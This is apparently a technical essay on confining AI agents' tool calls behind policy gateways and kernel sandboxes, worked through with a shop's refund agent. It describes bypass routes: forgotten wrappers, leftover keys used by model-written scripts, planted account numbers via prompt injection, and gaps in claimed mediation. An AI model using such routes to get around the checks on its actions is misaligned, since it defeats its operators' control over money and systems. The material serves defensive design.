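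The connection filter uses eBPF, which loads small programs into the Linux kernel, and leaves the machine's network unchanged. It applies to every process in a chosen group. If one of them tries to connect or send data to any address other than the gate's, the kernel blocks the attempt. Khan tested connections and standalone messages over IPv4 and IPv6, and the filter blocked all four combinations. Some kernels may let a process bypass the filter by connecting through a newer interface, so Khan suggests disabling that interface as well.

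Neither network level would stop the agent from saving a $900 refund request in the folder that the accounting program reads. To prevent this, Khan uses seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which operations a process may request from the kernel. In a test, the kernel refused a tool's attempts to write a file, open a local socket and create shared memory, all of which succeeded without seccomp.

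Blocking every file write would break tools that need a working folder. Landlock is more precise. It lets any process, even one without special privileges, restrict its own access to files and networks (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). In Khan's test, a tool could write to its working folder but not to a shared folder outside it. The test didn't restrict reading, so limiting what the agent can read would require more rules.

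Khan recommends the connection filter where the kernel supports it, or a namespace where the process doesn't need a network. Wrappers and static checks are for systems where neither is possible. The limits on files and local channels supplement the network levels, because each kernel mechanism closes only the channels it controls.

### One forgotten wrapper

A developer at the shop adds a tool that gives customers store credit through the payment provider. The refund tool has the wrapper, but the new tool doesn't:

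```
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    if gate.submit(run, key, needs_approval=True) != "release":
        return "not performed"
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)

def issue_store_credit(order_id, amount):
    payments.credit(order_id, amount)
```

If the wrapper is the only protection, the mistake lets the call through unchecked. The model calls `issue_store_credit`, the provider grants the credit and the agent tells the customer. The developer's tests pass because the tool does what it should. A policy that refuses unknown tools doesn't help, since the call never reaches it, and the gate's log has no record of the call. The shop may find out only when someone compares the provider's accounts with the log.

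An attacker would look for exactly this tool. Khan points out that planted text can only choose among the tools an agent has, so it can't create a path around the gate where none exists. A forgotten wrapper provides one. (A shell tool would provide many more.)

With the connection filter in place, the same mistake fails closed. The first time anyone uses `issue_store_credit`, the kernel blocks its connection to the provider and the tool reports an error. The developer has to fix a broken feature, but the shop hasn't given away any money.

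This works only if the filter blocks the provider's address. But SoundGate leaves the tool to make the payment, so a tool that can reach only the gate can't pay an approved refund either. If the shop allows connections to the provider so that approved refunds work, `issue_store_credit` can connect too, and the mistake fails open again. To fail closed, the shop has to move the payment to the gate's side of the boundary, making the gate, or a component behind it, the sole executor.

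Kernel enforcement also creates a new way for the system to fail open. If somebody forgets to turn on the filter, every tool works, whether or not it is wrapped, and no error appears.

### Checking the boundary at start-up

OpenParallax checks for this mistake by testing its own isolation. According to Fokou, before the agent process communicates with a user or a model, it tries to write a file on the host, read a known file, connect to an unauthorised address and access the engine process. If the isolation is correct, all of these attempts fail. Fokou writes that the program refuses to start if any succeeds, but according to OpenParallax's documentation, as noted earlier, it logs a warning and continues.

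The probes catch the most likely mistakes. According to OpenParallax's *Linux* page, Landlock can restrict TCP connections (which web requests normally use) only from kernel version 6.7. On an older kernel, the test connection would succeed and reveal the gap. The page also says that a process can't undo Landlock's restrictions once they apply, and that any process it starts inherits them. On Linux, a correct result at start-up should therefore remain correct while the agent runs.

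But an attempt can fail for reasons other than isolation. OpenParallax's documentation gives `/etc/shadow`, where Linux stores protected passwords, as the target of the reading test. Linux already denies ordinary users access to that file, so the attempt would normally fail even without isolation. The writing test is more informative because it uses `/tmp`, a folder where any program can usually write. Khan's Landlock test avoids this problem by first applying a rule that permits no writing anywhere and confirming that the kernel enforces it, so a machine that doesn't enforce Landlock can't pass by accident.

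Each probe also tests only one target. Even if a connection to `1.1.1.1`, the documented test address, is blocked, the agent might still be able to reach the old refund service on the shop's own network, and the provider might still accept a key that someone left in a settings file. The shop would learn more by trying to issue a one-cent refund from inside the agent's container, bypassing the gateway, and then checking with the provider that no money moved.

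The agent process runs the probes and reports the results itself. This is reasonable for catching configuration mistakes, since the agent hasn't yet read anything an attacker wrote. But if an attacker has already tampered with one of its libraries, the agent can report a block that never happened.

### A claim of complete mediation, corrected

Son's *Governed MCP* is a useful test of how hard it is to list every path by which an agent can act. Son built an experimental operating system, Anima OS, with a tool gateway inside the kernel. Agents run as WebAssembly, a portable program format whose code can use only the functions the surrounding system provides, so they can't edit the gateway or directly call the tools behind it.

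The first version of the paper claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". The July 2026 revision withdraws this. Son rebuilt the program that counts the paths and ran it on the real system, where it found 59:

| Kind of path | Total | Through the gateway | No check needed | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to WebAssembly agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls by ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

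Some paths need no check because they only read descriptive information or touch nothing that the policy governs. The six that still lack checks are `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`. Judging by their names, they let a program store data, retrieve it and send messages, which is much of what someone would need to steal data. Son plans to add checks in a later version.

The correction means the guarantee covers fewer programs, but doesn't remove it. By Son's account, WebAssembly agents can't make system calls themselves, so the six gaps presumably matter only for ordinary programs. For WebAssembly agents, the claim still holds under stated assumptions. One is that the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code has no flaw that lets an agent escape, but researchers have found such flaws in the compiler Son uses.

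The drop from 123 paths to 59 suggests that such a total depends heavily on what its author counts as a path, and a count can't include a path that nobody thought of. The figure of 18 functions is more convincing than the rest because the system is designed to refuse to load any function an agent requests that isn't on the list. Refusing by default makes the list complete, so nobody has to search for exceptions, as they would if the system allowed functions by default.

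### People still configure the boundary

The guarantee depends on people to write the kernel's rules and switch them on, so a sceptic could call those rules a convention too. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

A convention such as a wrapper works only if every developer remembers to use it in every tool and the agent process never runs foreign code. A structural guarantee such as a kernel rule has to be correct when an administrator applies it and whenever someone changes it, and the agent controls neither step. An auditor can check a dozen firewall rules in an afternoon, but can't check everything the agent process might do.

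It is therefore best to treat correct configuration as an explicit premise. If the configuration closes the other paths, refunds satisfy the policy whatever the agent process does. A configuration mistake can still break the guarantee, and a rule that allows too much will break it without an error message. The shop should use few rules, repeat its tests after every change and compare the provider's records with the gateway's.

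### Whether the argument is circular

Another objection is that the argument proves only that a gate enforcing a policy enforces that policy. Khan accepts that the proofs cover only the gate's own behaviour, not whether every action goes through it. But the gate's behaviour wasn't obvious, since the work exposed a bug in which one run's use of a key interfered with another run using the same key.

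A valid argument's premises normally contain its conclusion, so it is more useful to ask whether someone could find a premise false. That was possible here, since Son found six unchecked paths after claiming there were none.

Khan also considers whether the actions that went ahead in the framework tests, while a run was supposed to be paused, would get past a gate too. In a tool that has the wrapper, they would have to wait. The pause acts on the framework's scheduler, but the wrapper is inside the tool, where it calls the gate before the line that contacts the provider. The scheduler can start the tool too early or run it twice, but it can't change the order of those lines. For tools without the wrapper, the protection has to come from the kernel or the provider.

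### Rules inside the model

The remaining objection is that a sufficiently well-trained model would follow the rules without a gateway. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for building rules into an agent's reasoning. It draws on research into human organisations, which finds that people follow rules more reliably when they understand and accept them than when they fear being caught. The paper's agent receives the rules in its prompt rather than learning them in training. Before every consequential action, it must reason about the rules and then proceed, correct its plan or ask a person.

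They tested this on software agents that manage a supermarket chain's supplies. Across four scenarios with ten runs each, the agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs. Every request for human help was justified, and the reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds per action.

The strongest argument for this approach is that a model can apply a rule's purpose to a case the rule's author didn't foresee, which Bandara and colleagues say a fixed external rule can't do. For example, a gateway that limits refunds to $100 doesn't check whether the customer's photo shows a broken lamp or a different lamp. An agent that understands why the shop gives refunds might notice the difference.

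The test doesn't show much of this ability, though. In Bandara and colleagues' example scenario, an agent is about to contact a supplier that isn't on the approved list, which a written rule forbids. A gateway could check this rule by looking up a name, and could check the rule that orders above $10,000 need approval by comparing two numbers. The evaluation didn't run an external gate on the same scenarios, so it can't support the paper's claim that internal reasoning works better than external enforcement.

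The comparison with employees also has a weakness. External rules work poorly on people when they depend on surveillance, because people break them when nobody is looking. A gateway that holds the only payment key doesn't depend on surveillance or punishment, because the agent can't issue a refund without going through the gateway.

One of the two errors is more serious than the overall score suggests. In the scenario with a $45,000 order, the agent should have asked for approval in all ten runs, but it asked in only nine. The paper's perfect score for requests counts only those the agent made, so it leaves out the missing one. Bandara and colleagues explain that in both errors the agent found the right rules but reasoned to the wrong conclusion.

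A result of 38 out of 40 shows that a model can usually apply clear written rules to cases like these. If the runs were a random sample of the agent's future work, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 17 percent. At 5 percent, a shop whose agent took 200 consequential actions a day would see about ten wrong decisions a day. Even a perfect score on 40 runs wouldn't establish that errors are rare enough, since it would take about 30,000 runs without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

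Even that would describe only the average case. An attacker keeps trying inputs until one works, then reuses it. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method systematically against such attacks, and that the same request can produce different decisions on different runs. Better models will presumably make fewer mistakes, which helps with every action a gateway doesn't cover. But a low error rate only means that the agent process rarely breaks the rules, while a structural guarantee holds even when it does. For applications that need certainty, Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a deterministic enforcement layer.

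## Embedded, sidecar and standalone placement

The shop can load its gateway as a library in the agent process (embedded), start it as a companion process beside each agent (a sidecar), or run it as a separate service that many agents share (standalone). The code that checks a refund could be the same in all three, but they differ in what the gateway shares with the agent, and so in what a hijacked agent can read, change or avoid.

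### The refund agent in three places

An embedded gateway is a module that the agent's program imports. When the model emits `issue_refund`, the loop calls a function in that module, which checks the policy, attaches the payment key and contacts the provider. The gateway and the loop share memory, so the key is in the agent's memory too. They also share a user identity and a network address, and if the agent crashes, so does the gateway.

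*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) defines a sidecar as a companion process or container that sits next to one agent and shares its host and lifecycle. The paper's sidecars inspect messages between agents instead of executing tool calls, but the layout is the same. The shop's loop would send the refund call to the sidecar over the loopback connection, which carries traffic between programs on one machine. The sidecar has its own memory, and if it runs under its own user identity, it can keep the payment key in a file that the agent can't read. But the two usually share a network address. On Kubernetes, for example, a sidecar normally runs in the agent's pod, a group of containers that start together and use one address.

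A standalone gateway runs on another machine, with its own memory, address and keys. It keeps running when an agent restarts, and the shop's support, stock and marketing agents can all send their calls to it.

None of these placements meets all three sole-executor conditions alone:

| Condition for refunds | Embedded | Sidecar | Standalone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | No | Needs a separate user identity and file permissions | Yes |
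| No credential | No | Yes, if the agent can't read the sidecar's files and has no other copy | Yes, if the agent has no other copy |
| No other route | No | Needs a rule on the host | Needs a firewall or a rule at the provider |

An extra rule doesn't secure an embedded gateway, because the gateway runs in the same process as the reasoning loop. The kernel and the payment provider can't tell apart functions within a process, so a rule that lets the gateway make payments also lets the loop make them. For the same reason, the connection filter couldn't protect a tool that made its own payments.

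A sidecar needs more setup than just a separate process. If it runs under the agent's user identity, the agent can probably read its key file and edit its policy. The two also share a network address, so a provider that accepts the key only from that address will accept it from either one. Blocking the agent's direct connections therefore requires a rule on the host, where the kernel can distinguish the two processes, as in the connection filter described earlier. A standalone gateway has its own address, so an ordinary firewall can block those connections.

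### A sidecar the agent can avoid

Suppose the shop starts a sidecar and points the agent's payment settings at it, but leaves the network open and an old payment key in a settings file. Every ordinary refund goes through the sidecar, and its log looks complete. Then the model writes a script that uses the old key to contact the provider directly. The sidecar's separate memory kept the agent from tampering with the check, but using the sidecar was only a convention.

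In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) designed a gateway that records which person's authority each tool call used. It can run as a library, a sidecar, a proxy or MCP middleware. They rely on other controls to force calls through the gateway and acknowledge that a call that bypasses it produces no direct signal, so an investigator can only notice that an expected tool is missing from the records.

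A network interface does not prove that two programs are separate. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines AIOS, a system for running many agents that offers a fixed set of calls through a web server. Agents submitted by users run inside the server's own Python process, so they can skip those calls and use the server's internals directly. AIOS is therefore embedded for these agents, although it looks like a standalone service.

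A hosting provider can supply the missing rule, because it runs the machines. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, Google's managed gateway intercepts the outbound calls of agents that run on two of its platforms, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise, and refuses any destination that no access policy permits. But the gateway can base access rules on a request's contents only for MCP traffic. If `issue_refund` called the payment provider's ordinary web API, those rules could allow or refuse calls to the provider but couldn't distinguish a $40 refund from a $900 one. The shop would need one of the gateway's optional inspection services, or its own authorisation engine, to check the amount.

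### The dispute over embedding

Two of these 2026 designs seem to contradict each other on whether placement matters for security. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) presents ScopeGate, a set of fixed checks on the arguments of each tool call. It can run as application middleware, a sidecar or a central gateway, and Mellafe Zuvic holds that it is equally secure in each, provided that every call with side effects goes through the checks and the policy comes from somewhere the model can't influence. Zou and colleagues propose AgentKernel, a mandatory security layer underneath agents. They argue that a governance library can't guarantee that agents won't bypass it, because it shares their address space.

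Both claims can be true, since ScopeGate's is conditional. Zou and colleagues set much the same condition for their own system. They call its deployment form secondary and list an embedded library among the options, as long as the agent has no credentials or connections of its own. The disagreement is about what can satisfy that condition.

Mellafe Zuvic assumes an attacker who controls content but not code, and who can therefore plant a sentence in an email or a web page but can't change the framework, the tools or the policy. Embedding works under this assumption because the shop's code runs as its developers wrote it. If every tool that moves money calls the check first, nothing the model outputs can stop the check from running. Zou and colleagues distrust the agent's application code as well as the model. Once an attacker's code is running in the process, it can get past an embedded check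 in the ways Son described.

As defined earlier, A is everything the agent process could do, and R is the part of A in which every refund goes through the gateway. The content-only assumption limits the process to behaviours in which the shop's own code runs unaltered, whatever the model emits. If every tool has its check, all of those behaviours are in R, so an embedded gateway's guarantee holds for them. AgentKernel's guarantee, by contrast, is meant to cover all of A.

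Which assumption is reasonable depends mostly on the agent's tools. An attacker who can write delivery notes has no obvious way to run code in a support agent with three fixed tools. But if the agent has a shell, the text the model emits is a program. If that program runs with the agent's rights, anyone who controls the content the agent reads also controls the code it runs, and ScopeGate's assumption no longer holds.

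A poisoned model is another exception. Mellafe Zuvic notes that some model files can run code when a program loads them, but also argues that ScopeGate treats a poisoned model and an injected instruction alike. The two are alike when the poisoning makes the model propose a bad call. But if the agent process loads a file that runs code, the attacker's code runs in the same process as an embedded check.

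Neither paper tests the disputed point. ScopeGate's tests used only the embedded placement and attacked it through tool calls, not through the process's memory. Zou and colleagues describe an architecture and leave its security and performance measurements to later work. More testing would probably not settle much, because the answer follows from which code the attacker is assumed to control.

The embedded form of AgentKernel is harder to justify. If the library held the payment key, the key would be in the agent's memory, which would violate the system's own condition. Embedding makes sense if the library only forwards requests to a trusted service outside the process, which is how Zou and colleagues describe the component that holds an agent's private key. In that design, the developer imports a library, but the gateway is a sidecar or a standalone service.

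The boundary between agent and gateway can also lie within a single process. OpenFang, another system in Zou and colleagues' survey, runs agents inside the gateway's process, optionally as WebAssembly modules. When it uses these modules, the guarantee depends, as in Son's Anima OS, on the WebAssembly system keeping the agent's code away from the gateway's memory. OpenFang's checks are mandatory for agents it hosts, but an agent that connects from outside keeps its own tools, which OpenFang doesn't control.

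### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Zou and colleagues mainly criticize Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. By their account, its core is a policy engine called Agent OS, which runs inside the agent's application and evaluates written rules before each tool call or message to another agent. Other packages limit an agent's resource use and monitor its reliability. Another package, AgentMesh, gives programs cryptographic identities and can run as a sidecar. The toolkit works with agents written in Python, TypeScript, .NET, Rust or Go.

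According to its documentation, which Zou and colleagues quote, Microsoft's toolkit offers "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". The criticism is therefore accurate, but it concerns a guarantee that Microsoft doesn't offer. The toolkit provides a capable rule engine whose rules hold as long as the code around it works as intended. Zou and colleagues, who are promoting a rival design, also suggest using the two together, with Microsoft's engine deciding what to allow and a layer below the agent enforcing the decision.

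### What embedding is good for

Easy adoption is the strongest argument for embedding. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for agents that takes two lines of code to add. The developer imports its library and calls a function that patches the model libraries already in the program. The patch intercepts tool calls as they arrive in the model's response, so developers don't have to wrap each tool and can't forget one. It works with 14 agent frameworks. AEGIS still needs a separate server to decide on those calls, but a fully embedded gateway doesn't. No one has to run another service, change a network firewall or create a user account, so a small team may adopt a check when it would otherwise have none.

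A library can also read the agent's context directly, including the conversation, earlier tool results and the variable that supplied the refund amount. It can therefore detect a call to refund $400 when the agent has just read an order for $40. A separate gateway has this information only if the agent sends it. In both cases the context comes from a process that may be compromised, so the check must treat it as unverified. The shop's gateway therefore looks up the order itself, wherever it runs.

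### How much delay each placement adds

The third argument for embedding is speed, and the most detailed comparison comes from ordinary services rather than agents. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) examines service meshes, which control how the many small services in a large application call one another. A mesh often sends each request through a proxy, which parses and checks it before passing it to an application that parses it again. With a mesh called Cilium, checking the contents of web requests in a proxy roughly tripled latency, and parsing accounted for 62 to 77 percent of the increase.

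Meshlib moves the check into the receiving application, where it can use the request that the application has already parsed. Mostafaei and Van Liempd compared it with unmodified Cilium and two sidecar meshes, Istio and Linkerd, on a ticket-booking system with 37 services and 126 policies. Meshlib had the lowest latency on average and among the slowest 5 percent and 1 percent of requests. It used the most memory, but the differences were a few hundred megabytes in a total of about 27 gigabytes. The tests ran on one machine, so they didn't include delays between machines. A second measure, meant to separate the mesh's overhead from the application's own work, was too noisy to show a clear trend.

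These results are less relevant to agents than they first appear. Tripling a request's latency matters a great deal when one click sets off a chain of requests, but it matters less for an agent, which usually waits seconds for its model between calls. Meshlib's library also sits in the service that receives a request rather than the one that sends it. The shop would do the same by putting the check in its own refund service, outside the support agent. A hijacked agent can't access the refund service's memory, so this placement avoids the main weakness of embedding the gateway in the agent.

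Mostafaei and Van Liempd acknowledge that a compromised receiving application could bypass its own library, which makes Meshlib a weaker boundary than a sidecar. The shop might accept that risk for a small refund service that runs no model-written code.

AEGIS's library sends each intercepted call over HTTP to a separate gateway and waits for a decision. Over 1,000 calls on a local deployment, Yuan and colleagues report a median added delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 5 percent of calls taking longer than 14.7 milliseconds and 1 percent longer than 23.1. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values. If the gateway allows the call, the agent's own code runs the tool, and Yuan and colleagues exclude calls that bypass the library from their threat model. AEGIS therefore has the delay of a separate gateway without being the sole executor. Moving the payment key and the refund function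 into the gateway would make it the sole executor of refunds and would probably add little delay, since either the agent or the gateway has to contact the provider.

To see what such delays amount to, suppose a task needs 50 tool calls, one after another, and the model takes two seconds to produce each. The model alone takes 100 seconds. The table leaves out the time the tools need and any wait for a person's approval:

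| Check | Added per call | Added over 50 calls | Compared with 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule in the agent process (assumed) | 0.1 ms | 5 ms | 0.005% |
| Separate local process, at SoundGate's median | 1.1 ms | 55 ms | 0.06% |
| AEGIS on a local deployment, at its median | 8.3 ms | 415 ms | 0.4% |
| The same with an assumed 30 ms network round trip | 38.3 ms | 1.9 s | 1.9% |
| A language model that judges every call (assumed) | 3 s | 150 s | 150% |

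Multiplying a median by 50 gives only a rough total, because a few slow calls can make the actual total higher. But even if every call had AEGIS's 99th-percentile latency, the calls would add only about 1.2 seconds to the task.

A gateway's checks can add far more delay than its placement. In Gosmar and Dahl's tests on a laptop, fixed rules took well under a millisecond per message, while inspection by a local language model took several seconds. They also cite measurements of another multi-agent system in which passing a message between agents added about 7.2 milliseconds, or 0.11 percent of the total running time. For most agents, speed is therefore a weak reason to embed the gateway.

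Latency is a better reason to embed the gateway when the model isn't involved between calls. If the agent writes a program that reads 10,000 orders in sequence, AEGIS's median delay would add 83 seconds, while the assumed in-process rule would add one. The shop could avoid most of the delay by offering a tool that reads many orders in one call.

### Outages

A gateway that every refund has to pass can also stop every refund. Suppose the payment provider works 99.9 percent of the time, the gateway does too, and their failures are independent. A refund needs both of them:

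```
0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001
```

Refunds are then available about 99.8 percent of the time, and expected downtime in a 30-day month rises from about 43 minutes to about 86. Each further component a refund depends on adds another 43 minutes or so. With a sidecar, a central gateway, a credential service and the provider, all at 99.9 percent, availability is about 99.6 percent, or almost three hours of downtime a month.

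A second copy of the gateway helps if either copy can handle all the calls. If the copies failed independently, both would be down only one-millionth of the time. But they probably share a policy database and configuration, so a faulty policy would stop both at once.

An embedded gateway adds almost no downtime, because it mostly fails when the agent fails, and a crashed agent can't request refunds anyway.

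Sidecars and a shared service can have the same average downtime but fail differently. Suppose the shop has 100 agents. If they share one gateway, none of them can issue refunds during the same 43 minutes of the month. If each has a sidecar that is just as reliable, each agent still loses about 43 minutes, but at different times, so a complete stop is very unlikely unless the sidecars share a fault. However, staff have more small failures to deal with, because at any moment there is roughly a 10 percent chance that at least one of the 100 sidecars is down.

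Snap's gateway shows how much can depend on one service. It connects people and agents to more than 60 MCP servers with over 1,100 tools. In the week ending 11 October 2026, employees and Casper, Snap's internal agent, made about 1.6 million tool calls through it, and automated programs made several million more. The 1.6 million calls average about 2.6 a second, which isn't a heavy load for a web service. At that rate, an hour's outage would interrupt about 9,500 of them, along with the automated calls. Gosmar and Dahl recommend designing a shared proxy with load balancing so that it doesn't become a bottleneck or a single point of failure.

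### Stolen secrets

If the shop embeds the gateway in 100 agents and gives them the same payment key, 100 processes that read customers' messages each hold a copy of the key, and an attacker has to break into only one. Sidecars also require 100 copies, but if the shop sets them up well, the processes holding the key never run model-written code. A standalone gateway needs only one copy, which is easier to guard. But it may also hold the keys for email, shipping and customer accounts, so an attacker who breaks into it could act for every agent on every system it serves.

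The shop can reduce the damage by giving each agent or tool its own restricted key, if the provider offers them. A key stolen from one sidecar would then give the thief only that agent's rights. This is harder for embedded gateways and sidecars that act for many people, since each copy may need access to many people's logins.

Snap considered storing its users' login tokens for outside products in the gateway or in its general store of secrets. It chose the separate service mentioned earlier instead, partly because that service already renewed tokens and the gateway would have needed a second system to do the same. Keeping the tokens separate also protects them from someone who copies the gateway's stored data. It protects less against someone who controls the running gateway, who could presumably alter the requests passing through it.

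AgentKernel concentrates risk in a different secret, the key its central registry uses to sign every agent's identity. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who stole this key could forge an identity for any agent. Distributing enforcement among local components doesn't remove this risk if they all trust the same signer.

### Changing the policy while agents run

Suppose the shop discovers a wave of fraud and lowers the limit for refunds without approval from $100 to $50. On a standalone gateway, one change applies to every agent from its next call. With libraries or sidecars, the new limit has to reach every copy, and an agent whose copy hasn't been updated can still issue $90 refunds without approval. Changing the checking code itself, rather than the rules it reads, usually requires restarting every agent that embeds it.

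Meshlib handles such changes by giving each policy a version number and sending a service's traffic through Cilium's proxy until the library in that service confirms that it has installed the current version. Requests then go straight to the application. The proxy takes over again if the library shuts down in an orderly way. It also covers services that have no library, since Meshlib's exists only for Java applications that use the Spring Boot framework. The shop could similarly send calls to a central gateway until a sidecar confirms that it has the latest policy, and then let the sidecar decide them. The confirmation is only as reliable as the process that sends it, because a compromised application could confirm a policy and ignore it.

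Mellafe Zuvic instead requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation, so that nothing the model does can change the rules partway through. This suits a ten-minute support chat, but an agent that works for days would miss the noon change. The shop would then need a way to update the policy during a run, using a connection that the agent can't reach.

Central control also spreads mistakes quickly. If someone types $5,000 instead of $50, a shared gateway applies the error to every agent at once. The shop can limit the damage by trying the new rule on one agent first. This is possible with any placement, but it takes some planning on a shared gateway.

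### Tools that have to run on the user's machine

Some tools work only from the user's machine. Dana's agent may need to print a return label on the printer at her desk, which only her laptop can reach. A central gateway can approve or reject the print job, but a program on the laptop has to do the printing. Coding agents depend even more on local tools, because much of their work is editing files and running tests on the user's machine.

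The first version of Snap's gateway was a proxy on each employee's machine, where most MCP servers also had to run in containers. This worked for a few servers. Once there were more than ten, employees didn't want to run so many containers, and logins to products such as Jira and Slack expired about once a day. Snap moved to a hosted gateway so that it could release updates continually, see and control more of what agents did, and serve agents that run in the cloud.

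Hosting the gateway makes remote tools easier to use but doesn't bring local actions under its control. Google's managed gateway, for example, checks outbound calls only from agents on its two supported platforms, so it wouldn't detect a coding agent on a laptop deleting a file.

It is hard to make a local gateway the sole executor, because the agent usually runs with the user's own rights and many users can administer their own machines. Running the agent under a separate user identity helps. So does process separation like OpenParallax's, although the strength of that separation depends on the operating system. For actions that don't have to be local, the shop can keep the key off the laptop. An attacker who takes over Dana's machine could then print labels, read her files and request refunds in her name, but the refund requests would still go through the central policy.

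### Combining placements

The shop could use a local sidecar for quick checks and local tools, and a central gateway for everything that needs a valuable credential. A refund with a return label would go like this:

1. The sidecar parses the calls and rejects any with a missing or negative amount.
2. It sends the refund to the central gateway.
3. The central gateway authenticates Dana and the agent, checks the full policy, attaches the payment key and pays.
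4. The sidecar prints the label once the central gateway has approved it.

The central gateway has to repeat the sidecar's checks. If it accepted every request from the sidecar's address without checking, the agent could send requests from the same address and skip the sidecar. Alternatively, the sidecar could sign each decision together with a digest of the arguments, and the central gateway could verify the signature. Anyone with the signing key could then authorize refunds, so the shop would have to protect it as carefully as the payment key.

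Some rules can be enforced only in one central place. Suppose two agents handle messages about the same $160 order, and each proposes an $80 refund at the same moment. Each sidecar finds no earlier refund and allows the $80 because it is below the $100 limit. The agents together refund $160 without asking Luis. A central gateway can take the calls one at a time, record the first $80 before paying it, and hold the second call for approval. Any limit that depends on what several agents do, such as a daily total for the whole shop, needs the same central check.

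Gosmar and Dahl describe a wider combination for systems where many agents talk to one another. A proxy checks messages as they enter and leave the shared conversation, sidecars protect individual agents, and a listener receives a copy of everything. The listener adds no delay and can detect patterns that no single sidecar would, such as several agents working together. But it can't block a message before delivery, so for refunds it could supplement a gateway but not replace it.

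Snap also divides up the central part. Desktop programs such as Claude Code and Cursor reach the gateway through a local proxy, while remote agents such as Casper connect directly. The gateway has its own sidecar for authentication, checks permissions with a separate service, and relies on the token service to add users' credentials for outside products. This limits what an attacker gains from breaking into one component, but a call to an outside product may fail if any of these components is down.

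A small shop with one support agent probably doesn't need so many parts, and could begin with the placement that suits its riskiest tool:

| Placement | Circumstances that favour it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded | The process runs only code the shop trusts, mistakes are cheap to reverse, the agent makes thousands of calls in quick succession, or the team can't yet run another service | A separate gateway for any effect that a hijacked process must not be able to cause |
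| Sidecar | Tools have to run on the agent's machine, each agent has its own restricted key, or one failure must not stop every agent | Its own user identity, a rule on the host that blocks other routes, and a way to update every copy |
| Standalone | Many agents share tools, limits depend on what all of them do, credentials are valuable, or policies change often | A firewall or a rule at each target, a spare copy, and a local component for tools on users' machines |

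## What a gateway cannot prevent

A support agent that can issue refunds only through a gateway can still issue a bad one. Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement, where every effect passes through the monitor, from authorization, where the monitor releases the right effects. Their system guarantees confinement under stated assumptions, but they can only measure how well it authorizes effects.

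A gateway cannot stop a call that never reaches it. The kernel, the network or the payment provider has to prevent that failure of confinement. The limits below remain even when every call reaches the gateway.

### The right tool and the wrong account

Suppose the shop adds a `destination` argument to `issue_refund` for customers who have closed the card they paid with. Dana asks for a $40 refund on the fan. Somebody has planted a bank account number in the delivery notes, and the model copies it into the call. Dana and the agent are who they claim to be, the order exists, and $40 is within the limit, so the gateway allows the call and the money goes to the planted account.

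Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when somebody without its authority induces it to misuse that authority. Mellafe Zuvic, who takes the term from a 1988 paper by Hardy, applies it to systems that control which tools an agent may use but not which values it may pass to them. Moving a payment key into a gateway doesn't help by itself. If the gateway checks only the tool's name and the types of its arguments, the gateway becomes the confused deputy.

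Mellafe Zuvic found no default check on argument values in the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, or Stripe's Agent Toolkit. LangChain and LlamaIndex find the tool by name and run it with the values the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the available actions and the API key's permissions, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer the model chose. Developers can add their own checks, and the audit didn't cover Stripe's remote servers, so Mellafe Zuvic reports a gap in the defaults and doesn't claim a vulnerability in any product.

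ScopeGate fills the gap with fixed rules, which amount to this:

```
refuse  if the policy doesn't list the tool
refuse  if a restricted argument isn't on its list of approved values
refuse  if an amount isn't a finite number from 0 to the ceiling
refuse  if the call needs an idempotency key and has none
refuse  on any error
allow   otherwise
```

In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default path changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate refused the same call because the account wasn't on the approved list. It also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of disguises and malformed values. That set had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which refused amounts above the ceiling but let through the special value NaN ("not a number") because NaN is never greater than any number. The rule now requires an amount to be a number within range.

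Another test gave an attacking model 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate and told it the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls it made. Of the other attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless. This is some evidence, from one attacker with a small budget, that explaining a fixed rule does not help an agent break it. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. In a payment scenario, an agent based on Latam-GPT proposed the same unauthorised payout ten times, and ScopeGate refused it each time.

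A value is either on the list or not, so these results mostly confirm that the code works. Writing the list is harder. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no entry come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the shop's agent can edit customer records and the gateway reads approved accounts from those records, a planted note can get the agent to add an account to the records and then pay it. The shop could instead require customers to log in to its website to change their account.

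A list of permitted values also can't catch a wrong value that is on the list. If the model swaps two digits and refunds order 4520 instead of 4502, and both customers bought something for $40, the refund passes every rule. The gateway can catch this mistake if it has a record of which customer Dana is helping and refuses refunds on anyone else's orders. But if that customer bought two fans in separate orders and only one arrived broken, rules about accounts and amounts can't determine which order to refund.

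### OpenParallax's judgement under test

ScopeGate judges a few fields against a list. The validator in OpenParallax has a harder job, because it has to judge arbitrary file changes, shell commands and web requests on a personal computer. It works through four tiers, from fixed rules to a person:

| Tier | How it decides | Attacks it blocked, as reported | Median delay | Slowest 1% took at least |
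|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rules on the type of action and its target | 43 | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| 1 | 37 text patterns and a trained classifier, either of which can block | 163 | 1.9 s | 2.6 s |
| 2 | A separate language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
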